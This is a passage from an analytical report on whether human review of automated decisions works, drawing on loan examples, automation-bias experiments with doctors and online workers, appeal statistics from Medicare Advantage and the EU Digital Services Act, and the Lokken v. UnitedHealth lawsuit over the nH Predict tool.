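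The loan officer's glance was involvement, or an attempt at it. If the applicant complains and an employee reopens her file, that is intervention. In the dispute over the fine, the drivers' chance to contest a suspension is also intervention, so it doesn't answer the AP's objection that nobody looked at the case before the driver lost access.

The ICO warns that neither kind can be a token exercise. For intervention, it wants a reviewer with suitable training, the authority to change the decision, and access to all the relevant data and original facts. The reviewer must also consider any new evidence the affected person sends in. Spot checks by the organisation don't count as intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review.

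A bank that relies on weak human involvement may assume that the officer's approval exempts its refusals from the rules on automated decisions, and so never tell applicants that they can ask for a review. If a court then decides that the approval was a formality, the bank will have broken the law despite paying for a reviewer.

To meet California's test for human involvement, a reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other information and have authority to change the decision. Suppose the loan officer knows that the score of 590 is a prediction drawn from a credit file, knows that such files sometimes mix up different people's records, and can approve the loan if she disagrees with the score. She still fails the test if her screen shows only the score, because she has no other information to analyse.

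A reviewer's authority can also be mainly formal if reversing a decision takes much more work than confirming it. Suppose the officer can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a manager's signature and a half-page memo to reverse it. On a busy afternoon, she will probably reverse only glaring mistakes.

Colorado's act is stricter about evidence. A reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. For the car loan, the reviewer must look at the lender's record of the unpaid debt, since the score is only a calculation based on that record.

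The more detailed rules that the state's Department of Law adopted in November began as a proposal on 11 August 2026. The final wording may differ from the August proposal, which the law firm Duane Morris describes. Under that proposal:

- the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did;
- managers may not steer the result or retaliate against the reviewer;
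- the reviewer may not use automated decision-making technology in the review;
- the company must finish within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime;
- the reply must give reasons specific to the evidence rather than describe the software's general logic.

Suspending the outcome would help people like the Uber drivers a great deal, because they would keep working while they waited, but it wouldn't help the woman with the car, who still wouldn't have a loan. The August proposal also made the value of reviewing the available evidence a factor in whether a review is commercially reasonable, which brings that test closer to the one in *Mathews*.

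### What fits into 72 seconds

A reviewer who has the training, the authority and the right documents may still not have enough time. If a bank gives one officer 400 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, the officer has 72 seconds for each case, even without taking a break.

That is enough time for a useful check. The officer might spend 15 seconds reading the score and the main reasons for it, 25 seconds comparing the name, birth date and address on the largest debt with those on the application, and 15 seconds recording the result. The officer would then have a fair chance of noticing that the unpaid debt belonged to someone at a different address, provided the screen showed both addresses side by side.

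But 72 seconds is not enough to find out whether the debt is really hers. She may have lived at that address and left it off the form. To find out, the officer would have to call her, ask the credit bureau for its records or read other documents. Similarly, someone reviewing an Uber driver could see on a map that a trip took a long route, but would have to ask why. If the software had flagged twenty trips, a reviewer with 72 seconds would have less than four seconds for each.

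When the officer stops to investigate some cases, the rest get less time than the average. Suppose 20 of the 400 cases look suspicious and each needs 15 minutes. Those 20 take five hours, which leaves three hours for the other 380, or about 28 seconds each. An officer who has to finish all 400 therefore has a strong reason not to find anything suspicious. This pressure is separate from automation bias and would affect even an officer who distrusted the software.

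Giving every case ten minutes would solve this, but one officer could then check only 48 a day, and the bank would need more than eight officers to do the work of one. The alternative is to look closely at fewer cases. The large lender in the Colorado example needed 450 hours a year to review cases for the 3% of applicants who asked. Checking all 20,000 of its refusals for 72 seconds each would take about as long, at 400 hours.

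The longer reviews would almost certainly correct more errors among the people who ask for one, because reviewers have time to make a phone call. They do nothing for the 97% who don't ask, some of whom also have a stranger's debt on their file and don't know it. A sensible bank might use the quick check to find cases with mismatched addresses and send only those to an officer with more time.

### Records that would prove a real review

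Courts and regulators can't watch the officer at work, so they depend on the organisation's records. The simplest evidence is the caseload. If the bank's figures show that one officer handled 400 cases a day, they can tell without opening any files that the officer did not telephone many applicants.

The August proposal in Colorado would require companies to record who did the review, when, and with what authority and training. The record would also have to show what evidence was available to the reviewer, whether they had access to information about how the software works, and what they decided, and include a written justification.

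Some of these records are much better evidence than others. A training certificate shows only that the officer could have done the job properly. Timestamps can show that a review was too short, but a long review time proves little, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. A log of the documents the officer opened is stronger evidence than a list of the documents available.

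The written justification is probably the most informative sign of a real review, provided it contains something the reviewer could only have learned by looking at the case. "Score below cut-off, refusal confirmed" would fit any of the bank's refusals, whereas "Debt is at an address the applicant never gave; birth date differs; credit bureau confirms a mix-up" could only come from examining the applicant's case. Refusals that stand need the same detail, such as a note that the birth date matched and that the applicant acknowledged the debt by telephone, which is good evidence of a review.

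A note of this kind takes a few minutes to write, so a company can't honestly require one for every case while allowing 72 seconds for each. If it tries, staff will tend to paste in standard phrases.

### How often reviewers change the decision

Counting how often reviewers disagree with the software is not enough to show whether their review is meaningful, because both very low and high rates can indicate a problem. *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, a column in the German finance publication Cash.Online, advises companies to be suspicious if people almost never correct the system's proposals. The ICO warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system may be performing badly.

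Both warnings are reasonable, but neither rate is enough to judge the reviewers by. Suppose the software at each of two banks refuses 1,000 applicants. At the first bank, 10 of the refusals are wrong and the reviewers reverse nine of them. At the second, 90 are wrong and the reviewers also reverse nine. If neither bank's reviewers reverse any correct refusals, both have a change rate of 0.9%, but the first bank has one wrong refusal left and the second has 81.

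A high reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. Reviewers who reverse 60 refusals in 1,000 may have corrected 60 mistakes, or they may have corrected five and given loans to 55 people who didn't qualify. The rate also depends on which cases reviewers see. People who challenge a refusal often have a reason to, so we should expect reviewers to reverse a larger share of challenged refusals than of all refusals.

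The SCHUFA judgment creates a difficulty for lenders because its test is whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If a score is right in 98 of 100 cases, an officer who made no mistakes would follow it in those 98, yet a bank whose officers do so looks as if it has left the decision to software. To show that its officers really decide, the bank would need evidence of what they did in the 98 cases where they agreed with the score.

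Setting a target would make matters worse. If managers told officers to change 2% of decisions, the officers could do so by approving a few borderline applicants each week, and the figure would no longer be a useful measure.

A bank can tell the two situations apart by investigating some of the refusals that its reviewers confirmed. Suppose each bank picks 200 of its 991 confirmed refusals at random, and someone spends an hour on each case, contacting the applicant and checking the debts. The first bank would most likely find no mistakes, while the second would find about 16. The check takes each bank 200 hours, and it works only if the investigator uses evidence that the original reviewer didn't have.

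## How well do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Most laws that require human review of automated decisions assume that reviewers can recognise a wrong decision. A bank's records may show that a loan officer studied every refusal, but not that she would have spotted a mistaken one. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, from statutes to the manuals for risk-scoring software. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress the official's discretion to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that a person can tell a good output from a bad one, but Green argued that the vast majority of the research contradicts this assumption.

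### Green's evidence and an exception to it

Some reviewers trust the machine too readily. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. According to Green, American judges tend to err the other way, frequently keeping defendants in jail before trial when software that estimates their risk recommends release. These overrides aren't necessarily mistakes, since judges may know something the score leaves out. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

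A risk score can influence how officials weigh a case even when they disagree with it. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a score.

Green's most general argument is that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, so it makes little sense to ask the same staff to check its predictions. This is persuasive for pure prediction, because a loan officer probably won't beat a good statistical model at guessing who will repay. It is weaker when the reviewer has facts that the software lacks. The officer in the car loan example can notice that a debt belongs to someone at another address without being good at prediction.

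Green mentions one study in which reviewers did well. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score reports of possible child neglect or abuse by estimating how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the county's staff had overridden many of the software's faulty scores. The staff probably had other information about the families, which would explain why they did better than someone who sees only the score.

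### How automation bias arises

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the loan officer sees the strange address and confirms the refusal anyway. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The officer might never open the credit file because the software didn't mark it as unusual.

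Reviewers miss mistakes partly because people who already have an answer look for less evidence. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise AI programs that write code. Some of them took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the researchers describe their oversight as "efficient, not perfect". Relying on tests in this way is often a sensible way to save time, but the developer can then miss a fault that the tests don't cover.

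People also come to trust a system that is usually right. If 97 refusals in 100 are correct, an officer who investigates them learns that investigating is mostly a waste of time. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that deliberately built up this trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

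Those drops are large, but they don't measure trust alone. The baseline is cases in which the AI gave the right answer, so some of the drop is the loss of useful help. Every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions, so nobody knows how they would have done on those cases without the AI's help.

Longer-term effects are even less certain. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, only 51 of which dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. An experiment with six or sixteen cases can't reproduce the experience of a loan officer in her third year, who has seen tens of thousands of scores.

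Finally, disagreeing with a machine often takes more work than agreeing with it. The loan officer, for example, had to write a half-page memo for each reversal.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effects of effort and early trust in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Next to each table was a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly extracted by AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They varied three things at random:

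- whether participants who rejected a figure had to type in the right one;
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Participants who had to type in a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors, such as age and time spent. A bank that demands a memo for every reversal would probably see the same effect, with fewer reversals, both good and bad.

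Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a clear difference. The second result doesn't fit well with the idea that early success builds trust. Three correct figures may be too few to build it, or people may already have opinions about AI that three examples won't change.

An accuracy of 66% to 68% is poor, given that a participant who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Seventy-nine per cent of participants rejected a correct figure from BlackBerry that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

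Anyone can spot a stranger's address on a credit file, like a figure from the wrong column, by comparing it with the correct one. Colorado's unlawful income limits for cancer patients were more like the broken rules, because a caseworker had to know Medicaid law to notice them. The experiment suggests that most reviewers without that knowledge would have missed them.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics among them were more accurate than the enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts.

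More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours sceptical reviewers, so the results are weak grounds for a bank to hire sceptics. If only 3% had been wrong, sceptics would have had few errors to catch and many more correct figures to reject by mistake. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell from their results whether the suggestions helped or hurt overall.

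### Doctors, recruiters and lenders

Online workers earning a couple of pounds know little about corporate emissions and have little reason to care about them, but doctors also follow bad advice, despite their expertise and professional pride. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

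Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases in the flawed set had bad advice, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on those with bad advice was about 28 points. The 14-point gap also understates the effect on physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. As with the mammograms, though, the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice.

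The results look better when the AI makes natural mistakes, which are rarer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

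In another trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. Twelve observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, which is one for every ten wrong predictions. The 0.6% is therefore reassuring about pathologists and the model working together, but it mostly reflects the model's accuracy rather than the pathologists' vigilance.

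The study closest to the car loan case is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In 2023, they asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two job or loan applicants at a time. Some participants decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

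The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The discriminatory AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

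### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can miss the software's errors and can also reverse decisions that were correct. Suppose the software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *h* of those errors, and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

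The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from correct to incorrect.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong, an error rate of 3%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 120 and leaves 180. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, that adds 194 errors. The bank then has 374 errors, 74 more than it would have had without the review.

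The reviewer leaves 98% of correct decisions alone, but there are 32 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many new errors. To correct as many errors as they introduce, the reviewer would have to wrongly reverse no more than about 1.2% of the correct decisions, or catch about 65% of the wrong ones.

The same reviewer would be useful with worse software:

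| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |
| 3% | 300 | 120 | 194 | 374 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |

This reviewer helps only when the software is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If a bank improves its software but keeps its old review process, a useful check may therefore become harmful.

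The table may even be too favorable to good software, because it assumes that the reviewer always catches 40% of the errors, and the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports this effect in tests of people on false matches from face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to detect, presumably because the faces looked more alike.

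The condition also gives every error equal weight. In the example, the reviewer creates about 1.6 new errors for each one corrected. If a wrong refusal does twice as much harm as a wrong grant, and the reviewer looks only at refusals, the review is worthwhile even though it increases the total number of errors. Someone reviewing decisions to end disability benefits might well accept more errors overall to avoid wrongly ending someone's benefits. A bank would probably give more weight to its own losses on bad loans than to the harm to an applicant who goes weeks without a car.

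The dermatology trial allows a rough test with real people. Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *h* was about 34%. In the other 644 decisions, where the AI was right, they reached a wrong answer 67 times, so *f* was about 10%. The physicians made 128 errors with the AI's help, down from 215 on their own, but accepting every AI answer would have left only 92.

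The relevant comparison depends on the purpose of the arrangement. A hospital that wants to help its doctors should compare 128 with 215. Someone who defends human review as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes has to compare 128 with 92, and by that measure it failed. Multiple-choice questions do put the physicians at a disadvantage, because a doctor with a real patient can ask questions and re-examine the skin.

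This pattern also appears outside dermatology. In a 2024 meta-analysis of many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call it "synergy" when the pair does better than either alone. They treat synergy as the most demanding of three standards for oversight, above taking over when the system fails and catching its individual errors.

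### Testing the remedies

**Deciding first.** If the loan officer writes down her own decision before she sees the score, the score can't influence it. Green thinks this approach is promising and cites experiments in which it helped. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative* (2026) reports a trial in which Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it with 70 clinicians. Those who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a modest one. The clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

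That trial measured overall performance with a strong AI rather than how often clinicians caught its errors, so deciding first could still help them catch errors. But the dermatology physicians also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 initially correct answers when the AI was wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians influenced the AI. When the clinician decided first, the AI received the clinician's assessment along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that wants two separate opinions therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the software, as well as the software's answer from the reviewer.

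Explaining a machine's recommendations to reviewers has had disappointing results. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Citations had a similar drawback in the dermatology trial, where a source that seemed to support the AI's answer evidently made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician resisted the AI's advice in 8 of 23 decisions with apparent support and 23 of 25 without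 it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random.

Information about how far to trust a particular answer worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

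Information seems to help reviewers catch mistakes when it differs between right and wrong answers. "Refused because of an unpaid debt" explains an applicant's score, but it would make the refusal look more convincing even if the debt is someone else's. The address on the debt is more useful because it would match the applicant's if the debt were hers.

**Training.** The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and had learned how to evaluate AI output critically, but its errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that it wasn't enough. Green similarly concludes from older research that training can reduce automation bias but can't eliminate it. Knowledge of the work itself may protect people more. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced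 to rate a mammogram correctly, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

Giving reviewers fewer cases should help by leaving more time for each, and some indirect evidence suggests that it does. In the emissions experiment, slower participants caught more errors once the researchers controlled for other factors, but they also rejected more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide.

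The proper test of time pressure would be to give some reviewers a heavy caseload and others a light one, but none of these experiments did so. Having enough time does not ensure that reviewers catch errors, since the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than twelve minutes each, and still missed some. Reviewers do still need time to catch errors that only a telephone call would reveal.

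**Planted errors.** An organisation can slip cases with known errors into reviewers' normal work and measure what share they catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models write and test, recommends tracking this rate over time. It also suggests that planted errors keep reviewers in the habit of checking. That is plausible, but Beck and colleagues still list planted errors among ideas for future experiments.

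Planting errors is easier to justify as a measurement. If a bank plants 50 wrong refusals and its officers catch 20, its best estimate of *h*, the share of wrong refusals they catch, is 40%, with a plausible range from about 27% to 54%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because planting only mistyped digits would make the estimate too high. The bank should also include refusals it has already confirmed to be correct. Otherwise it would learn nothing about *f*, the share of correct refusals that officers reverse, and officers could pass the test by reversing everything.

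## How often do appeals correct errors, and what keeps people from using them?

A loan officer who checks 400 refusals a day doesn't know which of them are wrong, but the woman who wanted the car loan knows hers is wrong as soon as she learns about the stranger's debt. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that appeals let society use what losing parties know about mistakes. Appeals also save resources, because the higher tribunal has to hear only some of the cases.

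Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applications a year, 600 of them wrongly, and a careful review takes an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take 20,000 hours. If exactly those 600 applicants appeal, the bank can correct the same errors in 600 hours.

### Who finds it worth appealing

That saving depends on the wronged applicants coming forward and the others staying away. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the condition for this. Let *c* be what an appeal costs the person who brings it, *Rc* the return they can expect if the decision was wrong, and *Rn* the return if it was right. Only wronged people will appeal if

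*Rc* > *c* > *Rn*.

Suppose a bank loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and an appeal succeeds 80% of the time against a wrong refusal and 10% of the time against a correct one. The expected return from appealing is $800 for a wrongly refused applicant and $100 for a correctly refused one. If an appeal costs $300 in time and trouble, only the wrongly refused applicants will appeal. If it costs $50, everybody will, but the bank could limit appeals to the wrongly refused by charging a $200 fee. If it costs $900, nobody will appeal, but with a $400 subsidy the wrongly refused would.

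This theory assumes that applicants know whether the refusal was wrong. If the bank's letter leaves out the debt, the woman knows only that she was turned down, like everyone else who got the letter. If 3% of refusals are wrong, she would put her chance of winning at about 12%, so an appeal would be worth $120 to her, less than the $300 of trouble it involves.

The condition also assumes that appealing is about equally hard for everyone. A $200 fee is trivial for one applicant but two weeks' food for another, and a form that takes a healthy person an afternoon may be too much for someone who has just had a stroke. Shavell's original article considers both complications, but neither has a simple solution, because no single fee or subsidy suits everyone.

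The political scientist Edward Schwartz raised a different objection in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*. If only wronged people appeal, a judge can infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong, and reverse it without reading the file. But once every appeal succeeds, people with bad cases will appeal too, and an appeal will no longer show that the decision was wrong. Schwartz thought this was fatal to the theory. Shavell replied that appeal judges are supposed to decide on what happened at the trial, and that it would look improper to cite the appeal itself as a reason. This is a fair answer for courts, but a company that hears appeals against its own decisions may not hold to that standard, and may give in simply because contesting the appeal costs more.

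### Four million denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's own Medicare cover, which is mainly for people aged 65 and over. The plans require advance approval for many expensive treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

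That works out to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so about 9% of all denials were reversed. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI, so they don't measure whether AI makes denials more or less accurate.

The people who appealed were not a random sample, so the 80.7% overturn rate can't be applied to the unchallenged denials to conclude that another 2.9 million of them were wrong. If Shavell's filter works well, the people who appealed mostly had good cases, and most of the others were right to give up. But if it works badly, many of the others had equally good cases and were too ill, too busy or too discouraged to pursue them. The overturn rate is the same in both situations. To tell them apart, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of unappealed denials.

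Even the 380,000 reversals did not all correct mistakes by the insurer. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan and then sends it with the appeal, the patient qualified all along, but the reviewer had good reason to refuse the first request.

Government figures on care after a hospital stay give a better idea of how selection works. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) takes these figures from two studies by the health department's Inspector General. The last column is the product of the two before it.

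| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers ended up reversing a similar share of their denials for all three types of care, even though overturn rates make them look far worse at deciding on nursing facilities than on long-term care hospitals. One plausible explanation is that where more people appeal, the extra appeals are weaker. But the three types of care differ in many other ways, and a low appeal rate doesn't guarantee strong appeals. Patients of Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own hospitals, appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won just 51% of the time, the lowest success rate of any large insurer.

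The nursing figures suggest that patients are not good at choosing which denials to appeal. The average stay costs Medicare about $16,000, and 95% of appeals succeed, but patients let 82% of denials stand. Many probably didn't know how good the odds were, or found appealing harder than the paperwork suggests, though it's possible that most knew they had weak cases. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital. A patient who goes home to avoid that charge may never appeal.

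### Whether someone outside checks the answer

Insurers in several US programmes had to publish their 2025 prior authorization figures on their websites by March 2026. KFF collected the largest insurers' figures in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). On average, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own cover.

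The share of appealed Medicare Advantage denials that were overturned fell from 80.7% to 67%, but that doesn't mean appeals have become harder to win. The newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members rather than its number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025. If its members still rarely appeal, weighting by members lowered the average more than weighting by appeals would have.

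The insurers also didn't have to break the results down by treatment or publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Outside review of failed appeals may help explain the gap between the three markets. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no such automatic step. The Inspector General has suggested that it gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. It may also give them a reason to concede, since losing before the independent reviewer lowers a plan's public star rating.

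Shavell (2006) later made a similar argument in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, that the threat of appeal makes decision-makers more careful and costs little when they avoid bad decisions to forestall appeals. But in Medicare Advantage, an insurer that denies a request faces only about a one-in-nine chance of an appeal, while an insurer that upholds a denial on appeal is certain to face outside review. The insurer therefore has a much stronger incentive to get the second decision right than the first, which may help explain why so few initial denials survive an appeal.

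The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the three markets cover different patients and treatments. UnitedHealth's Medicaid plans, which had no automatic outside review, overturned 81% of appealed denials, while the other large Medicaid insurers that reported usable figures overturned between 22% and 48%.

Outside health care, the EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the answer to software alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body at little or no cost. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have challenged since 2024. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies handled about 1,800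 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

The 52% comes from a tiny and unusually persistent group of users, so it doesn't mean platforms get half their decisions wrong. The outside bodies have less power than Medicare's independent reviewer because they see a case only if the user brings it to them, and the platform doesn't have to accept their decision.

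### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, who lived in Wisconsin and had a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealth, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for some of his care and then stopped. His family appealed and lost, and his care cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). Dale Tetzloff, a 74-year-old who had had a stroke, also appealed and lost when the insurer stopped paying for a nursing facility after 20 days. He then paid an average of $7,000 a month for ten months.

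Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They blame nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the tool was the main factor in deciding how much care people got, and that UnitedHealth forced its nurses and doctors to follow the estimate regardless of the patient's condition. UnitedHealth answers that its physician medical directors made the decisions, not AI.

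The original complaint also alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, based on how often patients won their appeals. This is the same mistake as applying the 80.7% to everybody. Patients may well have won 90% of their appeals, but that doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong or that the tool caused the denials.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The other two rest on the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the patients have to show that the insurer broke that promise. That may depend, as in the Uber drivers' case, on whether the doctors did more than sign off on the software's recommendations.

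To find out what the doctors did, the patients need UnitedHealth's internal records, and the two sides fought over these for months. In March 2026 a magistrate judge settled much of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth must hand over:

- its policies and training materials for deciding on nursing-facility care since January 2017, more than two years before it began using the tool;
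- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement;
- evaluation and pay records for the care coordinators and medical directors who recommend how much care to cover;
- records of its internal AI review board, and of the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth.

UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who helped deny care to 300 members of the proposed class, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. It does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, which the judge thought irrelevant to the contract claims. That seems right for this case, because pay records could show whether a coordinator lost a bonus for approving 25 days when the tool estimated 17, whereas the code might explain the estimate.

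The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the patients' account, but stricter policies introduced along with the tool could also have caused the increase. The older documents may help distinguish the tool's effect from that of the policies.

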